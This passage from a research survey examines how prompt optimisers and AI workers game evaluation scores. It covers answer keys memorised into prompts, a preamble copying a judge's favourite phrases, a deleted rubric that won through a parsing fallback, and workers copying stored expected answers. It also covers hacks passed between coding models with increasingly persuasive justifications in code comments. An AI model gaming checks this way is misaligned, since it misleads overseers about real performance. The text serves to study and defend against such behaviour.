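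The team also deleted the answer key from the winning prompt and tested the rest on 100 test questions. The reward was 0.684 with the starting prompt, 0.731 with the shortened one and 0.767 with the full winning prompt. Neither increase is large enough to rule out chance. Lumer and colleagues call the shortened version a hand-written recipe and argue that a person could get most of the gain by writing down the rules. But the rules came from the search, so the experiment doesn't show that a person would have thought of them without it.

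Another test addresses the earlier question of why GEPA works. The team ran GEPA both with its usual written feedback on each part of the reward and with only a single overall score. Test reward rose by an average of 0.075 with the written feedback and fell by 0.021 with only the score. One of the two score-only searches accepted no changes, and the other found a prompt that did better on validation but worse on the test set. Two searches per condition is very few, but on this task GEPA's advantage seems to come from the feedback text.

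### Other benchmarks and other workers

New topics within one collection are a fairly easy test of transfer. Wang and colleagues also tested their 16 evolved agents on benchmarks not used in the search, running each agent eight times on each task. On the original benchmarks, the average success rate rose for 11 of the 16 agents, with a mean change of about +2.0 points. On a different benchmark of the same general kind, it rose for only 7, with a mean change of about −0.1 points.

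An average also hides changes in which tasks an agent can do, so a developer who looks only at the average would miss any real losses. All 16 agents solved some tasks that the starting agent had failed in all eight attempts, and all 16 failed every attempt at some tasks that the starting agent had solved. One agent's success rate on the banking tasks rose by 5.2 points while it gained 13 tasks and lost 10. Some of these changes are due to chance, because an agent that solves a task one time in ten will often fail eight times in a row.

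These experiments provide little evidence on whether a prompt tuned for one worker helps another. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 throughout, Lumer and colleagues used it as their only worker, and Nguyen and colleagues used one small model. Gong and Wen report that gains often fail to carry over between benchmarks, whichever model is the worker. Their records cover five workers, but each comparison is between two prompts on the same worker, so they do not measure how a finished prompt performs on a different model.

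A prompt's content gives some indication of whether its gains will transfer to a new worker. Required output formats and facts about a document collection apply to any worker, but a rule that corrects a habit helps only workers with that habit. For example, the rule against repeating failed actions helped a 7-billion-parameter model that kept repeating them, and a stronger worker may not need it. Transfer can be checked by scoring the old and new prompts on a few hundred questions with the new worker, which takes far fewer rollouts than another search.

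### Inferring the optimiser from its prompt

An optimiser writes from the evidence it receives, so its prompt shows much of that evidence. A list of answers means the optimiser could read the answers. A rule about one failure, such as citing a page that doesn't support the claim, suggests that the feedback included that failure. Statements about how the grading program reads an answer, like those in Zhou and Cheng's mathematics prompts, mean the feedback exposed part of the scoring. A prompt made mostly of general reminders may come from an optimiser that had little to diagnose, though none of these studies tested that directly.

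An optimiser can leave a prompt unchanged for different reasons. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, this happened on ALFWorld because the budget was spread too thinly, and on WebShop apparently because there was no recurring mistake to fix. Readers need to know the budget to tell these cases apart.

A sentence's presence in an optimised prompt does not mean that it helped. The program accepts or rejects each rewrite as a whole, so useless text survives if it arrives with a useful rule. In the first search by Lumer and colleagues, the answer key entered with the first accepted rewrite, and every later version kept it. The key's share of the prompt rose with the validation score across versions (a correlation of 0.83), simply because both grew as the search went on. The last two versions added more memorised facts and more instructions in capitals. They scored lower than the winner, but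 by less than the noise on 24 questions.

Reading a prompt is also a poor way to judge how much a passage affects the score. Nearly half of the winning prompt was an answer key, yet the prompt still gained about 0.08 on new topics. On the logic tasks, a harmless-looking request to be brief was associated with a loss of about eight points. To find out whether a passage matters, a developer has to delete it and run the worker again on questions that the optimiser never saw.

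## How prompt optimisers come to game the score

A loop can game a metric without changing any model's weights. It needs an exploitable score, a step that favours higher scores, and some text that carries over between rounds. Researchers first measured the effect in 2024, in conversations where a model repeatedly revised one piece of writing. By 2026 it had also appeared in the prompts of working systems, where the evidence is more relevant but much less controlled.

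### Gaming within one conversation

In iterative self-refinement, one model writes a text, a second model criticises and scores it, and the first revises it. The same model can fill both roles under different instructions. *In-context reward hacking* occurs when the score rises over these rounds but the quality of the text does not improve.

Two teams studied this kind of gaming in 2024. In *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and two co-authors had a model revise tweets to win more engagement from simulated readers. Engagement rose, but so did toxicity, which the goal did not take into account.

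Pan, He and colleagues (2024), a separate team based mainly at New York University, tested whether the score would drift away from quality in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They started with 23 personal essays from college applications. One model acted as both author and judge, using the same rubric in both roles. The rubric had 1-to-10 scores for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, plus an overall score on the same scale. In each round, the judge wrote feedback and scores, and the author rewrote the essay. Five rounds gave six versions of each essay, including the original.

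The team also varied whether each role could read the last round of the conversation or the last three. With 23 essays, the four combinations made 92 series, which the team ran with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three people with a background in the humanities then rated each version using the same rubric, and nobody rated two versions from one series. As a further check, an "offline" judge, which was the same model with the same rubric, scored each version without seeing the conversation.

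With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. After editing began, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. The judge and the raters agreed only on conventions, where both sets of scores kept rising. On depth, details and style, human ratings levelled off after one revision or fell towards the end. The loop corrected the grammar, but after that most of the rise in the judge's scores did not reflect any improvement that people could see.

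GPT-4's judge also gave inflated scores, but the gap was smaller, and human ratings rose in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem. Two models, both now several generations old, are weak evidence for a trend.

How much of the conversation the author and judge shared mattered more than how long it was. When both could read the same number of past rounds, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three shared rounds than with one. When one role could read more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant, though 23 essays per combination may be too few to detect a modest gap.

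Pan and colleagues suspect that when one model plays both author and judge, the two roles exploit the same misreadings of the rubric. However, the offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones, which complicates that explanation. If the revised essays had contained a trick that fools GPT-3.5 in general, the offline judge should have overrated them too. The inflation seems to depend on the judge seeing the conversation. That judge had read its own earlier advice, so it may have been rewarding the author for following it.

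This limits how far the experiment applies to prompt optimisers, whose judges usually score each answer in a fresh call. The essay loop also had no step that discarded low-scoring versions. The experiment does show that a score can keep rising for several rounds after the work has stopped improving, even when neither role is instructed to cheat.

### What changes when the text persists

In the theoretical companion to his field report, Wahi distinguishes self-refinement from prompt optimisation by how far an exploit spreads. In self-refinement, it affects a single answer, but once it is in a shared prompt, the worker repeats it on every later input. If the exploit were a stock phrase, a shop that handles 300 emails a day would send it about 9,000 times a month.

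The selection step also favours exploits that work on most inputs, whereas a trick in a conversation has to work only on the text at hand. An instruction in an optimised prompt usually survives only if the average score over many cases doesn't fall. Later rounds then start from a prompt that already contains the exploit. In the searches by Lumer and colleagues, every later version kept the answer key introduced by the first accepted rewrite, and a scoring trick can persist in the same way.

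Exploits can also persist in parts of a system other than the worker's prompt. Wahi points out that a revised judge prompt or a tuned rule for choosing among answers stores information from earlier rounds. A team that checks only the worker's prompt for gaming could miss these exploits.

### A prompt that copied the judge's vocabulary

Wahi's field report covers ten sets of test cases, nine from legal and commercial document review and one from code quality. Four of its cases show different ways a loop can raise a score without improving the work.

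In the first, a worker reads a contract clause, decides whether it breaks a rule, quotes the offending words and explains its decision. Human reviewers have already done the same for each clause. A judge compares the worker's explanation with the reviewer's and passes it if the two are equivalent.

The judge relied too much on particular words. In one case, the worker and the reviewer both rejected a clause that set a revenue target in a services agreement. The reviewer said such a target belongs in another type of contract, and the worker said the contractor could not control the result. Both reasons are sensible, but the judge failed the worker because its explanation lacked a standard phrase.

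The optimiser then changed the prompt so that the worker began every explanation with a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the worker's precision in finding defects did not change.

According to Wahi, nothing in the history of edits directed the optimiser to the judge's weakness. But the model that diagnosed failures read the failed cases along with the judge's verdicts, and repeated failures for missing phrases would be enough to suggest adding them. An optimiser could write such a preamble as a real attempt to correct the worker's mistakes. In Zhou and Cheng's mathematics searches, written feedback led the optimiser to the grader's habits in much the same way.

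The unchanged precision is weaker evidence of gaming than it seems, because precision measures whether the worker flags the right clauses, while the judge was scoring the explanations, which could have improved separately. The preamble is better evidence, because words repeated around every explanation cannot explain any particular clause. A blind comparison by contract reviewers would show whether the explanations had become more useful.

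The starting score may also have been wrong. If the judge was failing good explanations for their wording, 23.1% was too low, and 80.0% could be closer to the true rate. The optimiser would still have gained 57 points without improving the work, but the new score might not be inflated. The proxy gap Ĵ − J can start below zero, and an exploit can close it. Finding out which happened would require independent ratings of the explanations from before and after the change.

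### A deleted rubric that won

In the second case, the optimiser rewrote the instructions for a judge, a model that rated codebases from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. The goal was to reduce the judge's mean absolute error, the average distance between its ratings and a set of reference ratings.

One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder in square brackets. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose that lacked the expected rating fields. The harness could not parse it, so an error-handling routine silently filled in a 3 for every quality. The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the selection step promoted the placeholder. A person discovered the problem during an audit.

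A fixed rating can have a lower mean error than a real judge. Suppose experts rate five codebases 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4. A judge that rates each one a point too high puts them in the right order, but its mean error is 1.0. A program that always answers 3 gives the best and worst codebases the same rating, yet its errors are 2, 1, 0, 0 and 1, for a mean of 0.8. In Wahi's system, the original judge gave too many 4s and 5s, so a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings on average.

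The exploit depended on both the error handling and the metric. If the harness had rejected unreadable answers, the empty prompt would have had no score. A constant answer would have scored nothing if the metric had measured how well the judge ranked the codebases. A held-out set would probably not have helped, because the same constant would do about as well on new codebases with similar ratings.

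The deletion may have been accidental. Language models that rewrite long documents sometimes abbreviate a section that should stay unchanged, and the placeholder looks like that kind of abbreviation. If so, the exploit began as a mistake, and the prompt containing it won because it scored highest. This is the simplest way to game the score, because the optimiser needs no information about the scoring program and only has to produce enough variations for one of them to trigger a fault.

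The same harness could also fail on a sound rewrite. One such rewrite asked the worker for a list instead of a single structured record. The classifications in the list were correct, but the scoring program expected a single record and crashed. Depending on how the harness handled the crash, either the whole run stopped, or the prompt scored 0% and the program reverted the change.

### Correct rules removed to match a wrong label

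In the third case, the answer key was at fault. A program turned human reviewers' comments into labels by searching each record for a particular string. If the string was missing, the program labelled the clause as compliant, even when the reviewer had written that it broke a rule. One of the mislabelled agreements lacked tax clauses that the law of its jurisdiction required.

The worker correctly reported the missing clauses. The judge compared this with the label and marked it as a false alarm. The optimiser then treated the false alarm as an error to fix and deleted the tax rules from the worker's prompt. The score improved because the worker stopped reporting a real defect.

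Such a deletion could survive because the loop keeps any change that does not lower the training score. If a set has 17 cases and only the mislabelled one concerns tax, deleting the tax rules gains one case, or about six points, and loses nothing. In a larger set with several correctly labelled tax cases, the same deletion would have lowered the score. Held-out cases would help only if their labels were correct, but the same conversion program had probably processed them too.

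This case differs from ordinary gaming because the optimiser followed the answer key faithfully. Wahi therefore calls it a loss of capability, and treats the copied vocabulary as evidence of exploitation. Under the stricter definition by Skalse and colleagues, only the deletion counts as hacking, because only it lowered real performance. The practical difference is that a better judge would not have saved the tax rules, because the label itself was wrong and somebody had to correct it.

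### Answers within the worker's reach

In the fourth case, the worker rather than the optimiser found the exploit. In early tests on 47 contracts, workers could read files, including stored results from earlier runs that contained the expected answers. The workers copied those answers and passed all 47. In a clean environment without tools, the same prompt passed 68.1%.

Across all six sets of cases, workers that could reach old results scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The team noticed because workers passed a badly written case in the contract set that required an answer no honest analysis could produce.

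The clean runs removed both the stored answers and the tools, so the 32-point difference measures cheating alone only if the worker had no honest use for its tools. Some prompts told workers to use tools, and in one clean run this led to loops of failed tool calls. The 68.1% score may therefore understate what the worker could honestly do with its tools, although the copied answers prove that the 100% score was false.

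A leak of this kind damages prompt optimisation even if the optimiser never detects it. When every prompt scores 100%, the loop cannot distinguish good prompts from bad, and it accepts harmless and harmful edits alike. The optimiser can also write the exploit into the prompt. Wahi's checks blocked three proposed edits that told the worker to read files or run commands. The edits may have had innocent purposes, but in an environment with stored answers they would have led every later worker to look for the answers.

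The survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues sorts exploits by the part of the evaluation they attack, from surface features of the text up to the tools, tests and logs around the model. Copied answers are at the top of that scale and the stock preamble is near the bottom. An exploit's position is a guide to how far it departs from the task, but not to how much it raises the score. The preamble added 57 points to one measure, while the copied answers added 32 to another.

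### How much weight the field cases can bear

All four cases come from one author, who describes failures in a system he helped to build. He could not release the system, so nobody outside can rerun the cases. Every model in it belonged to one proprietary family, and models from other families might make different mistakes.

The sets are small, from 9 to 100 cases, and most have fewer than 20. The two pass rates for explanations could come from counts as low as 3 out of 13 and 12 out of 15. Each pass rate comes from a single run. Wahi found that repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by at most one case, but did not measure the variation properly. The larger differences are probably too big to be noise of that kind. The fall in error from 0.96 to 0.92 is small enough that it might not hold up if the test were repeated, but the promoted prompt had no rubric in it, so the failure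 is certain whatever the size of the gain.

The reference ratings for the code-quality set also have a weakness, because engineers rated 15 of the 54 codebases and a model tuned to agree with them rated the other 39. In the second case, therefore, one model's instructions collapsed when compared with ratings that came partly from another model.

The report includes the empty rubric in its log of automatic rejections, but according to its account of that incident, only a human audit caught it. This inconsistency makes the log a poor basis for estimating how often automatic checks would work. It doesn't cast doubt on the mechanism, which another team could reproduce from the description in an afternoon.

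The cases do not show how often optimisers game the score. Wahi recorded problems he met while building products and did not search for them systematically, so the eleven kinds of failure in his catalogue may be more or less common elsewhere. Measuring a rate would require a definition of gaming and a test of several optimisers on a fixed set of tasks under the same conditions.

### How often optimisers produce gaming prompts

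Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, made such a comparison for TextGrad and their own optimiser. They work at Distyl AI, which builds AI systems for businesses. PrefPO starts each round with two prompts and runs the worker under both. A model that does not see the prompts then chooses the better output by written criteria. A second step uses that model's comments to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool of prompts.

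The test used 148 requests from IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions, on which GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 tries. Each request had exact, checkable constraints, such as a minimum number of sentences or a banned word. Each optimiser rewrote each request separately for up to 15 rounds, with GPT-5 doing the rewriting and GPT-4o as the worker. The programs then checked the answers in 20 runs.

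Singhal and colleagues define "prompt hacking" as adding needless restrictions that make the checks easier to pass. For example, TextGrad changed a requirement of at least 50 sentences to exactly 65. Other prompts cut a 300-word limit to 200 or banned words that the original request allowed. The answer still satisfies the original request, but the restrictions leave a margin for passing the checks by ruling out answers the user had allowed. GPT-4.1 judged three times whether each prompt contained such a restriction, and the majority verdict was used.

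The table adds a rough calculation of how often the judge would flag a prompt if only length mattered. The judge flagged 12.8% of the original requests. Suppose that every stretch of text as long as an original request has the same chance of containing something that the judge would flag. A prompt L times as long then has a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.128)^L

of containing at least one.

| Prompts | Average length, relative to the original request | Flagged for needless restrictions | Predicted from length alone | Passed all 20 runs |
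|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 1 | 12.8% | | |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 2.2 | 31% | 26% | 75.7% |
| PrefPO | 4.7 | 37% | 47% | 82.4% |
| TextGrad | 14.7 | 86% | 87% | 84.5% |

The difference between TextGrad and PrefPO is far larger than chance would produce on 148 requests. PrefPO-Minimal, which tells the optimiser to make as few changes as possible, had a slightly lower rate than PrefPO, but this could easily be luck. PrefPO-Minimal also passed fewer requests. TextGrad's small lead over PrefPO in pass rate was within the margin of error, so its many extra restrictions helped little or not at all.

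Singhal and colleagues suggest that PrefPO does better because comparing two outputs is easier than grading one, and because it rewrites only the losing prompt, which gives bad edits fewer chances to accumulate. The length calculation points to a simpler explanation. Longer prompts contain more instructions, so a judge that flags a prompt for any one needless restriction will flag them more often. The calculation uses average lengths, and lengths varied widely, so the close match may be partly luck. Comparing prompts of equal length would separate the two explanations.

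The rates also depend on a judge that nobody checked against human readers. It flagged an original request for startup ideas because the request said to answer in English, although the user wanted that. The team reasonably treats the relative differences as more meaningful than the absolute rates. They also say that such restrictions make answers worse in ways the checks miss, but their experiment measured the restrictions, not the quality of the answers.

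These figures don't cover GEPA or MIPROv2, which look for one prompt that serves many inputs, because the test gave each request its own prompt. Searching for a shared prompt might penalise some of these tricks, since an instruction to write exactly 65 sentences would break requests that need 20. It might also reward a general habit, such as always stopping well short of any word limit.

### Exploits that pass between models as text

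An optimiser communicates with its worker only through text, so a hack in an optimised prompt works only if another model reads and follows it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested how readily that happens in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. The team, mostly at Meta, first gave small open models synthetic documents about a test environment for code, then trained them with reinforcement learning in that environment. The models learned to use its known weaknesses to get a pass for programs that did not solve the problem.

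The researchers then had two of these "source" models work with up to fourteen models without this training. They counted a program as a confirmed hack only if it used one of three known tricks, passed the weak test environment and failed a stricter one.

The table shows results for one source, a 14-billion-parameter model. In the first column, another model wrote code after reading ten of the source's passing programs for other problems. In the next two, the source wrote a plan in ordinary language and the other model wrote the code. With revision, the source could rewrite its plan after reading the code and the test results. In the last column, the same kind of model without the training took the place of the source.

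| Model that wrote the code | Hacks after reading ten programs | Hacks from a plan, one attempt | Hacks from a plan, with revision | Hacks from a clean planner, with revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 6.4% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 13.3% | 19.4% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 16.0% | 40.9% | 0.0% |

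The first column gives the share of programs that contained a hack, and the others give the share of problems on which at least one attempt contained one, so the columns are not directly comparable. Still, Llama never copied the trick from example programs but often carried it out when instructed to in a plan. A model that does not pick up an exploit by imitation may therefore still follow it when a prompt optimiser writes it as an instruction.

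The version with revision is also close to prompt optimisation for a single problem, because one model rewrites the guidance for another after each test result. With Llama, the rate was 22.3% when Llama revised its code under a fixed plan, and letting the source revise its plan raised it to 40.9%. For the commercial models, most of the rise came from extra attempts under a fixed plan.

Test feedback can also bring out an exploit that a check of first attempts would miss. GPT-5.5 almost never used the trick on its first attempt after reading the source's programs. After reading ten examples, however, it used a hack in 24.9% of the cases where its own program failed and it received the error messages.

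The researchers also removed the source and let later models learn from one another. Each model read k passing programs from the previous one, without knowing which were hacks. Whether the hacks spread depends on

R = kθ₁/u₀,

where θ₁ is the chance that a model writes a hack after seeing exactly one among its k examples, and u₀ is the chance that it solves a problem honestly after seeing none. Suppose a small fraction x of the passing programs are hacks. A model that reads k of them has a chance of about kx of seeing one, and then writes a hack with probability θ₁. Its passing programs therefore include kxθ₁ hacks for every u₀ honest solutions, and the new fraction is about Rx. With five examples and a θ₁ of 0.1, hacks spread if the model solves 40% of problems honestly (R = 1.25) and die out if it solves 80% (R = 0.63).

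Honest solutions generally diluted the hacks across the full set of problems, but on hard problems the hacks persisted in several chains. In Gemini 3.1 Pro's chain, the hacks became more common, and the code comments contained increasingly persuasive justifications for them. These comments spread because the programs containing them passed and the next model read them, even though the study used no optimiser to select them.

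The hacks in this study arose during reinforcement learning in an environment with deliberate loopholes, so its rates don't show how often a prompt optimiser would invent one. Hu and colleagues also found that several models that assigned tasks chose the hacking coder more often than the clean one, because its record showed more passes. Those models did not adopt the hack themselves. A prompt optimiser that keeps whichever version scores best makes the same choice from the same kind of record.

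## Why optimisation finds a metric's errors

A program can raise a score without changing the worker's prompt, either by training the worker's weights or by sampling several answers to each question and returning the one that scores highest (best-of-n). In his theoretical paper, Wahi compares both methods with prompt optimisation. All three can exploit the same flaw in a metric, but they differ in how they reach it and in what remains afterwards.

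### Three ways to raise a score

Take again the stock phrase that wins over the shop's judge, and suppose the worker happens to write it in 2% of its replies.

With reinforcement learning, each update can make the phrase a little more common until the worker nearly always writes it. This can happen even if the phrase was very rare at first, because a language model gives some probability to almost every sequence of tokens.

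Best-of-n does not change the model. The customer gets the phrase whenever at least one of the n sampled replies contains it. The probability of this is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 15% for n = 8 and 87% for n = 100. If the worker almost never writes the phrase, sampling will not produce it.

A prompt optimiser can go from 2% to nearly 100% in one edit by telling the worker to end every reason with a particular phrase, even one the worker has never written before.

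| Method | What changes | What remains afterwards | Usual limit | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training weights | The model's numbers | A new version of the model | Data, compute, a penalty on drift | Weights, which are hard to interpret |
| Best-of-n | Which answer goes out | The scorer and the selection rule | Samples per question | The pool of answers and the choice |
| Rewriting prompts | Instructions and examples | A new version of the text | Rollouts, tokens, edits | The text itself |

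When developers combine the methods, the exploits combine too. If a new prompt raises the phrase from 2% of replies to 20%, best-of-8 returns it 83% of the time. If the shop later trains a model on the selected replies, the model learns to use the phrase. Checking only the last step would not show where the phrase came from, so Wahi recommends testing the combined system even when each part has passed its own tests.

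### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

The reward-hacking survey by Wang and colleagues offers a general explanation, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, which attributes hacking to three forces. *Objective compression* is the loss of information when a rich goal is reduced to a single score. Very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument for the same result, can then get the same score. *Optimisation amplification* is the pressure that pushes a model towards these blind spots, because exploiting them is often an easier way to get a high score than doing better work. In *co-adaptation*, the model and evaluator change in response to each other and develop shared blind spots instead of removing them.

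Wahi accepts the outline but adds two qualifications. First, compression doesn't guarantee hacking, because a single number can still rank answers correctly. If a judge adds 0.2 to every score, the scores are wrong, but selection still picks the best answer. Second, co-adaptation requires someone to change the evaluator. A prompt tuned against a frozen judge adapts only to a fixed target, and a defence that works there may fail once a team starts revising the judge as well.

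The hypothesis fits almost any case of hacking after the fact, so it is more useful for sorting cases than for predicting them. Predicting how much damage an optimiser can do requires knowing how wrong the metric is and how much the worker's behaviour can change.

### A limit on the gap

For a worker that follows policy π, write the proxy gap as

g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π).

The gap may not be zero at the start, so the effect of optimisation is the change g(π) − g(π₀), where π₀ is the worker under its starting prompt. (Wang and colleagues subtract in the other order, so their gap has the opposite sign.)

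The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the worker has moved from its starting behaviour. For one input x, it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the answers y that the new policy gives. Averaging over inputs gives the distance d, which is zero if nothing has changed and grows when the worker often gives answers that used to be rare.

Let e(x,y) = R̂(x,y) − R(x,y) be the metric's error on one answer, and let M be the difference between its largest and smallest possible errors. The gap is the average error, so if D(x) is the probability of input x,

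g(π) − g(π₀) = Σ D(x) [π(y|x) − π₀(y|x)] e(x,y),

where the sum covers all inputs and answers. For each input, the terms in square brackets add up to zero, because both sets of probabilities add up to one. Subtracting the same constant from every error therefore leaves the total unchanged. If that constant is the midpoint of the error range, no remaining error is larger than M/2, and

|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ (M/2) Σ D(x) |π(y|x) − π₀(y|x)| = M × T.

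T, half of that sum, is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies can give to the same event. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, states that T is at most √(d/2). Hence

|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M√(d/2).

If M is 1 and d is 0.02, the gap can change by at most 0.1. Once d reaches 2, the formula gives a limit of M, which isn't useful because the gap can never change by more than M anyway.

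This is a ceiling, and a method can stay far below it. Wahi uses an example with three possible answers to show that a method that moves farther isn't necessarily worse, because the direction of the change matters as much as its size. All three answers are worthless, each has a starting probability of one third, and the metric wrongly gives the middle one a score of 1. A policy with probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 is at a distance of 0.28 from the start, but its gap falls from 0.33 to 0.15. A policy with probabilities of 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 is at a distance of only 0.013, but its gap rises to 0.40.

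Wahi does prove that if one method can produce every behaviour that another can, its worst possible gap is at least as large. This result ranks training above prompting only if the model can learn to imitate every prompt, which depends on its design and the training budget. The result also concerns the worst behaviour that exists, which a search through a larger set may never find.

### Why limiting a prompt's length is different

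Best-of-n comes with a limit on d. Rank every possible answer by its score and let u be its percentile, from 0 to 1. The highest of n random percentiles has the density nuⁿ⁻¹, compared with a density of 1 for a single answer. The divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) under the new density. Since the average of log u is −1/n, this comes to

d = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Ties between answers can only reduce the divergence, so in general d ≤ log n − (n−1)/n, a bound that Wahi credits to Beirami and colleagues. The bound is 0.19 for n = 2, 1.20 for n = 8 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Combined with the limit on the gap, it means best-of-2 can change the gap by at most 0.31M. From n = 20 upwards, the combined limit is above M and gives a developer no information.

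Prompts have no such formula. Suppose the instruction to add the stock phrase raises its frequency from 2% to 98% and changes nothing else. Then d = 0.98 log(0.98/0.02) + 0.02 log(0.02/0.98), or about 3.7. Best-of-n would need more than 110 samples per email before its bound reached 3.7, but the optimiser got there with one short sentence. Three pages describing what the worker already does would leave d close to zero.

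A limit on edits has the same weakness. One edit can replace a large block of text, and many small edits can add up to a new prompt. Such limits make a prompt easier to review and restrict how many test cases an optimiser can copy into it, but they don't control d. To control d, a developer has to compare the worker's outputs under the old and new prompts. Calculating d exactly requires the probabilities of whole answers, which companies that sell access to a model often don't provide.

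### Scores that rise while quality falls

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI study that predates nearly all prompt optimisers. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of comparisons needed, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the "gold" score instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences to serve as the metric. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model, using reinforcement learning or best-of-n.

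The metric's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score closely followed αs − βs², which peaks at s = α/(2β). Here s = √d, and the constants α and β depend on the reward model. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the result at n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted s(α − β log s) instead. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* found that this second formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

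Reinforcement learning moved much farther from the starting behaviour than best-of-n for the same change in score. Gao and colleagues concluded that this distance, d, should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimised, because a model can drift in ways that affect neither score. At equal metric scores, the two methods looked much more alike, although the gold score peaked higher under reinforcement learning.

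Random error in the metric cannot explain the fall. If the metric's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, then a gain of one point on the metric brings an average true gain of

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

When quality and noise have equal variances, half of any gain in score is, on average, a real gain in quality. The real fraction is never negative, so this kind of noise makes a score too optimistic without making the chosen answer worse on average. The same is true of a prompt search whose only problem is selection luck. Quality falls as the score rises only if the highest scores go disproportionately to bad answers.

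The study also bears on a claim behind the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, that hacking gets worse as models get smarter. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters showed almost the same gap between metric and gold scores. Larger reward models and more training data helped, so in this setting the quality of the metric mattered more than the strength of the language model. But Wang and colleagues expect hacking from models that can reason about how they are evaluated, which models from 2022 could barely do.

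### Four possible shapes

A rise followed by a fall is one of four shapes that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes for best-of-n and similar methods. The paper distinguishes them by plotting true quality against the metric's percentile u and looking at the slope at each end.

| As n grows, expected true quality | Slope of quality among low-scoring answers | Slope of quality among high-scoring answers |
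|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Up or flat | Up or flat |
| Rises, then falls (hacking) | Up | Down |
| Falls, then rises | Down | Up |
| Falls throughout | Down or flat | Down or flat |

Expected quality can have more than one turning point even when the true reward is bounded, contrary to the theorem behind this table. Suppose quality is 0 for the lower half of answers by metric score, 1 from the 50th to the 90th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.9th, and 1 above that. Expected quality is then 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ. It rises from 0.40 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to about 0.05 near n = 45, and climbs to 0.99 by n = 5,000. The four shapes do cover every case in which quality changes direction at most once as percentile rises, which is a reasonable first assumption for a metric that is only wrong about its top scores.

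Khalaf and colleagues also saw the rise and fall in experiments with small Pythia models. In one experiment, they set the metric equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. In *From Curiosity to Caution (2026)*, accuracy on the GSM8K arithmetic problems also rises and then falls as n grows.

Prompt search has no parameter like n that steadily moves answers up the metric's ranking. Each rewrite can change behaviour in a new direction, so a prompt optimiser's curve doesn't have to follow any of these shapes.

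### A worked example with five answers

Wahi works out one case exactly, without a language model, using numbers he chose to illustrate the theory. A worker can give any of five answers, a to e. Half the time it gives a, which is worthless. The best answer is c.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Rare-error metric | Common-error metric | Direction f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | −1 |
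| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2 |

The rare-error metric scores d and e too high, which the worker rarely gives. The common-error metric is accurate or nearly accurate for everything except a. The expected true reward at the start is 0.3085.

Three methods then optimise against each metric. Best-of-n uses up to 4,096 samples. The other two multiply each answer's probability by a factor and rescale. The flexible method, which stands in for weight training, uses the factor exp(λR̂), with λ up to 20. The restricted method, which stands in for prompts, uses exp(tf), with whichever t between −2 and 2 gives the highest metric score, so it can only shift probability towards the e end or the a end of the fixed direction f.

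The table gives each method's result at its largest budget. Wahi reports the main scores, and the other figures follow from his formulas.

| Metric | Method | Distance d | Metric score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-error | Starting behaviour | 0 | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| Rare-error | Flexible | 2.66 | 0.923 | 0.398 |
| Rare-error | Best-of-n | 5.30 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| Rare-error | Restricted, prompt-like | 1.22 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
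| Common-error | Starting behaviour | 0 | 0.751 | 0.309 |
| Common-error | Flexible | 0.47 | 0.895 | 0.095 |
| Common-error | Best-of-n | 0.69 | 0.900 | 0.000 |
| Common-error | Restricted, prompt-like | 0.44 | 0.870 | 0.042 |

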